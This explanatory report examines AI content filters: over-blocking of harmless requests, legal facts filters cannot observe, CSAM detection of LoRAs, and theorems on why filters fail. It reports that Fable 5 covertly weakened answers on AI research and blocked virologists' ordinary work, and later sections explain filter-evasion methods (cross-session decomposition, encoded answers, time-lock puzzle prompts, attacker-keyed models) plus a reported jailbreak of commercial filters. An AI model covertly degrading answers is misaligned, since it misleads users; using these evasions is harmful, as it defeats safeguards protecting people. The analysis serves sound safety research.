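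Researchers have studied what generative AI systems wrongly block much less than what they wrongly allow, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). The available evidence suggests that wrongful blocks heavily affect people whose work or identity involves words that filters associate with harm.

Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist would have triggered them constantly. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task over harmless requests. Since the August update, most everyday health questions get through, but the model still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker one. If Anthropic banned people after ten blocks, a virologist doing ordinary work might be banned within a morning.

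AI researchers had a different complaint. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building advanced AI models, and didn't tell the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the effect fell on one profession, and many of its members were furious. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, while warning that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. Visibility matters because people can report a wrongful block only if they know about it.

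Other mistakes depend on which groups a text mentions. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on words for groups, such as Jews, Muslims and gay people. The services tended to block posts that argued against hate speech, reclaimed an insult or used dialect, and they missed coded hate speech that named no group. Lowering the threshold to catch more coded hate speech would also block more innocent posts, and raising it would do the reverse.

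Filters based on language models show a similar pattern. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on sentences from the web. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%. At least one older filter had already flagged every sentence in this comparison, so the rates for ordinary text would presumably be lower. Some of the gap may also come from pornographic pages, because a simple list of sexual words produced a similar gap. Such pages may also help explain the most extreme result, in which Llama-Guard flagged 96% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, because the word list flagged 99% of them.

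Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide which to remove. The students would have kept 91% of what the language-model filters flagged. The filters are probably wrong less often than this suggests, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The students were also judging whether a sentence should stay in training data, and someone might reasonably keep a sentence there that they wouldn't want a chatbot to say.

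Better training can reduce over-blocking without a looser threshold. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a programming question. The filter in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* wrongly flagged 4.8% of them. Across XSTest and a similar test, versions of *PGuard* wrongly flagged between 6% and 15% of requests on average, compared with 22% for a rival filter called SIREN.

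## Can a filter tell whether material is illegal?

To measure a filter's errors, someone must first sort test items into permitted and prohibited. When "prohibited" means "illegal", the sorting often depends on facts that don't appear in the text or image, such as whether an accusation is true or whether the person in a picture consented to it. A filter can use only the item itself and any other information the service has, and lawful and illegal items can look exactly alike.

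### The facts that decide

Laws differ between countries, so the table is only a rough guide to what usually decides each category.

| Category | Fact that usually decides | Can a filter detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known CSAM | Whether the file matches one that an authorised body has catalogued as illegal | Yes, if the file is on the list |
| Newly made CSAM | Whether the image shows a child in a sexual way; in the US, sometimes also whether the child is real and where someone keeps the image | Partly: it can estimate age and detect sexual content, but not whether the child exists |
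| Intimate images of adults | Who the person is, and whether they consented | It can detect nudity and sometimes identity, but not consent |
| Defamation | Whether a damaging claim about a real person is true | Sometimes, if reliable public records exist |
| Copyright | Whether the user has a licence, or the law makes an exception | It can detect close copies of catalogued works, but rarely licences or exceptions |
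| Hate speech | Which country's law applies, and what the speaker is doing with the words | It can detect the wording, and the context only in part |
| Malware or weapons instructions | What the user wants them for, and which skills and materials the user already has | It can detect the subject, but mostly has to guess the rest |

Whether "The mayor took a bribe" is news or possible defamation depends on whether it is true. A filter with access to a search engine could look for reports of a conviction, but it would find nothing about most private people. Similarly, a novelist who asks for three pages of her own book, word for word, may own the copyright, but the filter cannot tell this from the pages alone. German law generally prohibits displaying a swastika, with exceptions for purposes such as teaching and art, while American law generally allows it. A security tester whose client has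 agreed to a simulated attack may need the same malware as a thief. Weapons instructions help someone who lacks only the last step far more than someone without materials or skills.

A service can collect some of these facts, for example by asking for proof of a profession or estimating the user's country from a network address. Users can lie about their profession or disguise their location, but these checks are better than having none.

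A developer can also avoid the legal question by prohibiting more than the law does. Most filters work this way, since they enforce the developer's rules rather than the law. For sexual images of children, this blocks very few legitimate requests. In the other categories it blocks more. For example, a chatbot that refused to repeat any accusation against a living person would avoid defamation claims, but it would be useless for discussing the news.

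### One picture, with and without consent

Suppose an actor needs a nude picture of her character for a film poster but would rather not pose for it. She gives the designer an ordinary photograph of herself and a signed agreement, and the designer makes the picture with an image generator. Later, her former boyfriend uploads the same photograph with the same request. If the generator happens to use the same random numbers, the two pictures will be identical.

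The designer's picture is lawful in most countries, but the former boyfriend's is a non-consensual intimate image, and many countries criminalize sharing or even making such images. A filter that receives only the request and the pictures has to treat both cases alike, so it either blocks the designer (a false positive) or helps the former boyfriend (a false negative). Moving the threshold only changes which mistake it makes. More training data wouldn't help, because nothing the filter receives differs between the two cases.

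The service could ask Maya to confirm her consent through her own account. This would work reasonably well for people who have accounts and check them. But consent covers a particular use, and Maya agreed only to a poster. If the designer later posts the picture on a pornographic forum, the offence takes place long after the picture was generated.

Refusing to make nude pictures of any real person would protect Maya from her former boyfriend. It would also stop the designer from making a poster, but that seems an acceptable loss. A developer that wants to offer sexual images of adults has a harder job. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* described companies walking a "tightrope" between users who want explicit material, which is not a problem in itself, and the growth of non-consensual deepfakes, which led Congress to pass the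 TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025.

### Catalogued files and new ones

Filters work best on CSAM that someone has already found. Once an analyst confirms that an image is illegal, software computes a digital fingerprint of it, called a hash. The hash goes on a list that companies can check files against without holding the image themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, offers this check to small businesses through a tool called *Image Intercept*.

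An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so these lists usually include perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the picture does. A simple kind shrinks the picture to a small grid and records, as a string of ones and zeros, which squares are lighter than their neighbours. If h(x) is the string for picture x, two pictures match when

d(h(x), h(y)) ≤ k

where d counts the positions at which the strings differ and k is a small number. A resized or slightly darkened copy therefore still matches.

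A match shows that a file is a copy, or nearly a copy, of one that an analyst has already judged. The software doesn't assess what the picture shows, so it can't recognise a new one. The British government acknowledges this limit in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which describes a scan that border officers can run on a traveller's phone. In about 15 seconds, the scan compares the phone's contents with a police database of millions of files, but it can't detect new abuse images.

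An image generator produces a new picture almost every time. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that matching against known files cannot flag novel AI-made material. Matching can still stop a user from uploading a known image for editing, help developers clean their training data, and catch an AI-made picture that reappears after an analyst has listed it.

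The number of new files is growing quickly. According to the government's factsheet, the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the reported increase implies about 13 the year before. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 it received more than 1.5 million, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The NCMEC figures count reports rather than separate images, and they also rise when companies search harder, so they don't measure how much material people are making.

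A service needs a classifier to catch new material, and there are two main ways to build one. An organisation with legal permission to handle confirmed abuse images can train a classifier on them directly. Everyone else can combine two ordinary classifiers, one for sexual content and one for apparent age, and block a picture when both scores are high. The combined version needs no illegal training data, but it misses a picture if either classifier does. If each caught 95% of the relevant pictures and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 90%. Appearance is also an unreliable guide to whether someone is just under or just over the legal threshold of 18, so the combined version wrongly flags some young-looking adults and misses some older teenagers.

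Outsiders can say very little about how often the real classifiers are wrong. Africa and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose the test sets, which makes the classifiers hard to validate. Researchers can test most other filters by collecting their own test items, as Wu and colleagues did with 18 filter models, but collecting illegal material to test these classifiers would be a crime. Outsiders therefore have to take any error rate that a vendor publishes largely on trust.

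The British regulator Ofcom has still decided that such tools are good enough to require. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that if Parliament approves, large platforms will have to look for previously unseen CSAM from February 2027, but only in publicly shared content. Platforms will also have to permanently ban any adult they find sharing it, with a few exceptions. A false positive could therefore be very serious for the user, so someone should look at the picture before the ban.

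### Lawful to keep, illegal to send

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled on whether a man could be prosecuted for keeping AI-made sexual images of children at home (*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring them to a minor. A lower court dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court upheld that dismissal.

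The judges followed three Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that people may possess obscene material at home, even though the law can prohibit selling it. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish possession at home when the images show actual children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it rejected the government's arguments for extending the ban to virtual images. In Anderegg's case, the government conceded that the images did not depict an actual child and could not be linked to one. The images therefore fell under *Stanley*, not the exception in *Osborne*.

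The judges wrote that they had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" but were not free to redraw them. One judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from further Supreme Court guidance, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *7th Circuit* (2026). *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. For now, the decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

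So in those states, a person may lawfully keep an obscene image of a child who doesn't exist in a private home, but may commit a federal crime by sending it to someone else. Anderegg still faces the charge of making the images he was entitled to keep. If the child is real, keeping the image is also a crime. In Britain, making, possessing and distributing such images are all illegal, including when AI made them, so a file that is lawful to keep at home in Chicago could be illegal to possess in London. According to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), Germany also punishes generating, possessing and distributing CSAM.

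No filter could work this out from the picture. No filter on Anderegg's laptop stopped him either, because he ran the model himself. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the message to NCMEC in October 2023, which led the police to him. If he had kept the images to himself, perhaps nobody would ever have found them.

Companies that do find such images have little reason to sort the protected ones from the rest. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, predicted this two years before the ruling. Pfefferkorn (2024) wrote in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that some AI-made CSAM is protected speech in the US, but that some is not, including faked pornographic images of real teenage girls. She expected platforms to report all of it, which would overload a system that already received more than 30 million reports a year. This makes sense for a platform, because wrongly reporting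 a lawful image harms it much less than missing a real child. The police and NCMEC then have to work out which images show real children.

The ruling has angered campaigners. Jankowicz (2026), in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, objects that the 2002 decision concerned images made without real children, while AI models learn from real pictures. Researchers at Stanford found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Jankowicz concludes that real children were "necessarily" used to make AI-generated CSAM.

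This objection is serious because the Supreme Court relied partly on the idea that making virtual images creates no victims. But "necessarily" is too strong. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite research showing that a model can combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult pornography, so it might produce such images without having trained on any. The objection also applies at least as strongly to whoever assembled the training data as to the person with the laptop. It gives Congress and the Supreme Court a reason to reconsider the law, but it doesn't show that the Seventh Circuit misread the precedents.

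### Why the worst category is the hardest to test

Developers normally test a safeguard by trying to defeat it, which they call red teaming. They ask for the prohibited material in many ways and count how often they get it. With CSAM, each success would create an illegal image. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, even trying to generate one is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the US, whatever the tester's intention.

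The Anderegg ruling does little to protect testers. It covers possession in a private home, not in a company's office, and it leaves the charge of producing the images in place. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, examined the constitutional limits on prosecuting people over computer-generated images, and those limits might protect some of a tester's results. But few company lawyers would allow such testing, because testers can't know beforehand whether an image will resemble a real child.

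Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford want Congress to create a safe harbour that would let technology companies rigorously test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. After the scandal over Grok's images in January 2026, Pfefferkorn called in *The New York Times* for immediate hearings on the idea, as Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* records. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to cover AI-made material in their laws and to enable a similar safe harbour for good-faith work on preventing CSAM. In the meantime, Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, tells companies to make their tests realistic while staying within the law, though for CSAM these two requirements nearly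 contradict each other.

A safe harbour would have drawbacks. Testing would create abusive images, some of which might resemble real children, and staff would have to look at them. An offender might also claim to be a tester, so the law would need to say who qualifies and what must happen to the results. Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but questions whether xAI, which makes Grok, is much interested in making its model safer. Legal permission helps companies that are afraid of being prosecuted for testing, but it doesn't make a company test if it doesn't want to.

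Britain has gone further than the US. In November 2025 its government proposed letting ministers designate approved testers, and MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) gives the IWF as an example. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the tests would cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM. The provision became law on 29 April 2026 as part of the Crime and Policing Act.

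The Act lets ministers make regulations that can protect the people or organisations they authorise to test, but it does not itself authorise anyone. It also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. Only some of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces. In August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the new offence as not in force.

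That offence already has a defence for people who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A conscientious tester might well succeed with it, but only after being charged, and the tester would have to prove it. Most companies would therefore rather have a minister's written permission in advance.

### Checking a model without making a picture

In a paper published in April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, a child safety charity, found a way to do part of this testing without producing any images. They study LoRAs, add-on files that specialise an open-weight image model in a particular style or subject. Offenders make LoRAs that specialise a model in CSAM, sometimes of a particular child, and the files are small enough to share easily.

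LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. A model stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers. Fine-tuning with a LoRA leaves a grid W as it is and adds a correction:

new grid = W + ΔW, where ΔW = B × A

B has few columns and A has few rows, so together they take up far less space than W. A site that hosts these files needs to work out what a given ΔW makes the model good at.

The method, called Gaussian probing, relies on the way these generators work. They start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture appears. The researchers attach the LoRA to the model, give it random noise without any written request, and let it go through the steps. At each step they record the numbers at chosen points inside the model. They never convert the result into a picture. If H(t, ν) stands for the numbers recorded at step t from starting noise ν, they calculate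 the average over T steps and m samples of noise:

Φ = (1 / mT) × the sum of all H(t, ν)

Φ is a summary of how the model behaves with a given LoRA attached. A simple classifier then learns to distinguish the summaries of harmless, pornographic and CSAM LoRAs.

A classifier like this can succeed for the wrong reasons. For instance, people who make pornographic LoRAs might tend to use different training settings, and an offender could easily evade a classifier that relied on this by copying the harmless settings. To check for this, the researchers trained about 1,000 harmless and 1,000 pornographic LoRAs with randomly varied settings. They then tested whether the method could tell two harmless datasets apart, which it shouldn't be able to do if it responds only to sexual content. For two of the three base models, it did little better than chance on this test but still separated harmless from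 pornographic LoRAs well. For the third, SDXL, it also seemed to pick up some quirks of the datasets.

They also changed the size of the numbers in LoRAs from Civitai, a popular site for sharing models, without changing how the LoRAs worked. A rival method that reads the numbers directly then performed much worse, but Gaussian probing did not.

For the main test, the team compared LoRAs from Civitai with CSAM LoRAs that stayed with organisations authorised to hold them.

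| Base model | CSAM LoRAs tested | CSAM LoRAs caught | Harmless LoRAs wrongly flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | All | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | All | 4.21% |

The method also flagged about 2% to 4% of the pornographic LoRAs as CSAM. The researchers suspect that some of these were trained on abuse images and so were flagged correctly.

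The press release described this as 100% accuracy, which is true only of the CSAM LoRAs, and there were few of those. The method caught all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it would have had about a 5% chance of doing that even if it really missed 15% of such LoRAs. It also caught all 74 for FLUX, and it would have had about the same chance of doing that with a true miss rate of 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they are not claiming near-perfect detection in real use.

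The check would also wrongly flag about 4,200 of every 100,000 harmless LoRAs made for FLUX. Civitai reports hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month. Its staff couldn't lawfully run the LoRAs to settle doubtful cases, so they would have to rely on descriptions, sample pictures and the uploader's history, or pass the file to someone with legal authority to examine it.

A second method needs even less. Africa and colleagues read the LoRA's numbers without running the model at all. Their reasoning starts from a simplified LoRA that has learned one subject. Its correction can then be written as

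ΔW = γ × w × aᵀ

where a is the cue that sets it off, w is what it adds to the picture in response, and γ is how strongly it does so. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers the direction of w from ΔW. Changing the cue or the strength leaves that direction alone, so an offender can't easily disguise the subject by using an unusual trigger word.

The classifier was tested only on harmless LoRAs, trained on faces of adults, young people or children, and not on CSAM LoRAs. It identified the age group with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the subject was hidden behind a trigger word, it still scored 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for young people, so faces near the legal age limit are hard to classify here too. The classifier also detects only age. A LoRA for drawing one's own children at the seaside would presumably set it off, so a real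 screening tool would need to detect sexual content as well, and nobody has shown that the combination works.

Still, such tools could help sites that now depend on what uploaders choose to tell them. Africa and colleagues found detailed training records in only 21% of the 63,288 image LoRAs they examined on one large site. Uploaders can also write false descriptions.

Both methods check whether someone has specialised a model for abuse, not whether a model can produce abusive material at all. Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for LoRAs trained directly on CSAM. They did not test for harmless-looking LoRAs that become dangerous when combined, or for what an ordinary model can do before anyone adapts it. A hosting site can use their method to screen uploads. But to find out whether a determined user could get an abusive picture past its filters, the developer of a general image generator would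 still have to try it, which remains a crime in most places.

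## Has it been proved that filters must fail?

Researchers have proved that filters must fail in some cases. For some rules, no filter can be right every time, and for some models, no filter that uses little computing power can catch every harmful request. But nobody has proved that filters must fail often, or that every model is easy to misuse.

The two identical pictures in the film-poster example prove that a filter must fail in one simple case, where it lacks a fact about consent. The theorems in this section are less obvious because most concern cases where the text contains all the relevant information and a filter still can't reliably classify it.

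### Programs that no filter can fully predict

Chatbots write a lot of software, so a developer might want a filter that blocks any program that would do harm when run. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can do this correctly for every program. They relied on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs do rather than what their code looks like. It proves that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

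No filter can correctly tell, for every program, whether it would ever erase the user's files. Suppose one could. For any program P, a programmer could write a new program that runs P in a sealed-off part of the computer and erases the user's files if P finishes. The new program would erase the files only if P finishes, so someone could use the filter to find out whether P finishes or runs forever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

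This holds however large or sophisticated the filter is. But it concerns all possible programs, and a filter could still be right about nearly all the programs people actually ask for. It could also block every program it can't verify, which would stop all the harmful ones along with many harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but add that predicting what programs do is still hard in practice, as anyone who works on detecting malware knows.

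Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some procedure can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. This is because such a procedure could serve as the filter, and a perfect filter would be such a procedure. If no such procedure exists, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts.

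Infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice. There are infinitely many powers of two, but only 20 of them are among the first million whole numbers. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. A filter could be wrong about infinitely many texts and still make only one mistake in a billion requests, if people hardly ever ask for those texts.

Perfect filters exist for some rules, such as a ban on a fixed list of phrases. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists in principle as a huge list, though nobody could compile it. When a model acts through tools, a monitor can stop each forbidden action before it happens. For example, a computer can block a program from erasing files without anyone having to predict whether the program would try. The monitor must check every action against a definite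 list of forbidden ones, and this method doesn't help with text that a person will read and act on.

### Disguised answers and harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues also wanted a result for texts of limited length. They assumed that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer, and that the user may know how to undo it. A coded version of a forbidden answer should then be forbidden too, because the user can recover the original. But for any harmless text, there is some code that would turn a forbidden text into it. A filter that sees only the answer, and doesn't know which codes the user knows, can never rule out that a harmless text is a forbidden one in disguise. If Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length n, and P is the set of texts that the filter may permit, then

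P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

so the filter must block everything or nothing.

This conclusion is extreme because the assumption behind it is unrealistic. A code that turned a recipe for explosives into "Happy birthday" would have to contain practically the whole recipe, so anyone who knew the code would not need the chatbot. Simple codes that don't depend on the answer tend to produce visibly scrambled text, which a filter can block. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the result doesn't cover filters that read the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's newer one does. The model must also encode its answer accurately, and a chatbot that can run programs comes much closer to doing this than an ordinary image generator does.

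Their other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together elsewhere. For example, the parts of a piece of ransomware (a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) may each have ordinary uses. Blocking those parts would also block honest programmers, but if the filter allows them, the user can assemble the ransomware where the filter can't check it. Making the filter more accurate doesn't help, because it may have classified every part correctly.

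The main limit on this method is that the user must already know which pieces to ask for and how to assemble them. A chatbot that can write the letters of the alphabet can supply the pieces of any text, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know which letters to ask for. The method is therefore most dangerous when the pieces are hard to make but easy to assemble.

A service could try to limit how much its permitted answers reveal in total. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured this by how much more confident a user becomes in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If p₀ is the user's confidence beforehand and p₁ is the confidence afterwards, the leak is

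p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

If someone starts with four equally likely possibilities and ends up 90% sure of the right one, the information gained is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15. If the answers are independent and each leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most kε.

A developer can crudely guarantee this limit by withholding answers at random. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak 1 unit, and the developer will accept a total leak of 1 unit over 100 questions. Then ε is 0.01, and the service can answer only one question in 100. Honest users who ask the same questions also get only 1% of the usual benefit.

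Cleverer schemes can do better, but the paper proves a limit for them too. A scheme that keeps the leak small can be very useful to honest users only if those users want to know different things from the attacker, or if the answers make the attacker more confident of something harmless. A toxicology student and a poisoner want many of the same facts, so a service can't restrict one without restricting the other. It could restrict someone who wants a cake recipe much less. Limiting the number of questions also helps, because it reduces k, but only if the service can recognise a person who opens several accounts.

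*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, improving a model's accuracy on permitted questions can make a forbidden answer easier to reconstruct.

### Bringing out rare behaviour

Safety training makes harmful answers rare, and Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a user can make them common again. They treated the model as a mixture of two components:

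P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the bad component's share, which may be tiny. The input changes these shares. If the model reads an input s, then

odds of the bad component = (α / (1 − α)) × (P₋(s) / P₊(s))

so sentences that are more typical of the bad component raise its odds. The theorem assumes that each sentence drawn from the bad component adds, on average, at least β to the logarithm of these odds.

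Wolf and colleagues used models from the Llama family to estimate that β might lie between 5 and 20, and log(1/α) between 18 and 30. If β is 10 and log(1/α) is 20, the bad component's share starts at about one in 500 million, and each sentence multiplies its odds by about 22,000. Two sentences therefore make the components about equally likely, and a third makes the bad one far more likely.

The full theorem scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It assumes that the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the input. Then some input of about

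(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With the same numbers and an ε of 0.1, this comes to 2.4, or three whole sentences. If more training made the bad component a million times rarer, the user would need four.

Other common precautions also lengthen the input the user needs, but they don't make such an input impossible. If the service generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the user needs less than one extra sentence. If a system prompt tells the model to behave well, the user needs extra text roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals become part of the input and favour the good component, so the user has to write more to outweigh them.

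The paper's abstract applies this to any behaviour that the model has some probability of showing, but the theorem also requires the model to contain a component that keeps behaving badly whatever the input, and that stays different enough from the good component sentence after sentence. A model that produces a bad sentence by chance and then carries on normally may not contain such a component. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so the researchers used a model they had fine-tuned to behave badly as a substitute. They measured traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, and did not measure whether the model would help with crimes.

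The theorem doesn't involve a filter. The inputs in its proof are undesirable text, which an input filter might well detect, and Wolf and colleagues accept that limits on input length could help in theory. The theorem gives developers good reason not to rely on safety training alone, but it doesn't prove that filters must fail.

### Puzzles that take too long for the filter

A proof that does concern filters comes from cryptography. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) considers a filter that reads requests before they reach the model. The filter's builders can try requests on the model but can't see inside it, and the filter uses far less computing power than the model. Most real filters also use far less, because a large one would be slow and expensive. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest commercial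 models.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computation. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers to get n, chooses a starting number r, and uses as the key

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times. More computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For a billion squarings and an n of about 600 digits, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, but cryptographers have long believed it.

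Ball and colleagues proved that such a puzzle can hide a harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary. Take any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. If these puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, there is a model, and a second source of prompts, with three properties:

- The second source's prompts get harmful outputs from the model.
- The model behaves normally on almost all of the harmless prompts.
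- No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

Because the filter, unlike the model, doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, it must either let the harmful prompts through or block the harmless ones along with them.

"Much faster" here means that if the model takes time t, the filter's running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε below 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If ε were a half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that took well under a million. It wouldn't cover a filter that always used a tenth of the model's computing power, because a tenth of t eventually outgrows t^ε. So the result is relevant to real filters because they are small, but their size alone doesn't show that it applies to any particular one.

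The model in the proof is also unusual, because it includes a special routine for finding and solving these puzzles. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by the paper's co-author Greg Gluch, that for every honest model, someone could therefore build a malicious replacement that defeats the filter. This doesn't mean that an honestly trained model already in use is open to the same attack.

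Ball and colleagues reasonably answer that an outside body that can't inspect models needs a filter that works for all of them, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They also cite research in which real models behaved unexpectedly under special conditions. But a company that wants to filter a model it trained itself has a different problem, for which the theorem is much less informative.

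Some evidence suggests that attackers can exploit the gap in computing power in practice. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, researchers inspired by the theorem got forbidden information past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The experiment shows that those filters had a weakness, which their developers might repair. The word "always" in the headline overstates the theorem, which covers only some models and only weak filters. The formal proof also depends on the 1996 puzzle, which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. The paper leaves open whether the proof works with newer puzzles.

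### Filters that check or rewrite

An output filter has more information, since it sees both the request and the answer. Ball and colleagues proved that even an output filter with more computing power than the model can fail. For every model and every prompt, there is a second model, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful under some measure of harm. No efficient filter can tell those outputs from the first model's ordinary answers to the prompt.

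In the proof, finding out whether an output is harmful takes far more computation than the filter can do. The paper compares this with harm that appears only when someone acts on an answer. Its example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. A filter might find nothing wrong with the plan, and the harm would become clear only after the company followed it.

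The theorem therefore has little bearing on plainly illegal images. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and people can tell from a picture itself whether it shows the sexual abuse of a young child. Filters for such pictures still make mistakes because of imperfect training or doubtful ages, but the theorem does not explain those mistakes. The theorem matters more for software with concealed effects, or for advice whose consequences take time to appear. Even there, the researchers constructed the measure of harm for the proof and did not take it from any law.

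A filter could also rewrite a suspicious request instead of blocking it. Ball and colleagues connected this idea to watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in text that can survive some editing. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, some harmful prompts survive them too. An efficient filter limited to those edits must then either reject such a prompt or let the model produce something harmful. It can't reject all such prompts without also rejecting harmless ones.

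This theorem doesn't cover a filter that rewrites requests drastically, because no known watermark survives every kind of edit. But such a filter might lose what an honest user wanted. The formal version also assumes that the attacker and the model share a secret key. An honest developer's model wouldn't share a key with attackers, but a model that somebody had secretly tampered with might.

### Stronger filters and filters that look inside

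The main theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. But Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that such a filter wouldn't solve the problem. If the filter could be trusted, the developer could use it to answer users instead of the untrusted model. If it couldn't, the developer would have the same problem with a second model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety must receive at least as many resources as capability, but their proofs don't establish this. Equal resources may not be enough, because their appendix shows that if the attacker and the model share a secret, a filter can fail even when it runs for longer than the model. Equal resources may also be unnecessary for an honestly trained model, because the theorem doesn't show that such a model is vulnerable.

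Another answer, which takes less computation, is to look inside the model. The theorems cover only filters that examine what goes in and what comes out. A filter that reads the model's internal numbers can use work the model has already done. If the model has solved a puzzle, for example, those numbers may contain some trace of the solution, so the filter doesn't have to solve it again. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) argues for detecting jailbreaks this way, and Anthropic's two-stage filter already reads some of Claude's internal numbers.

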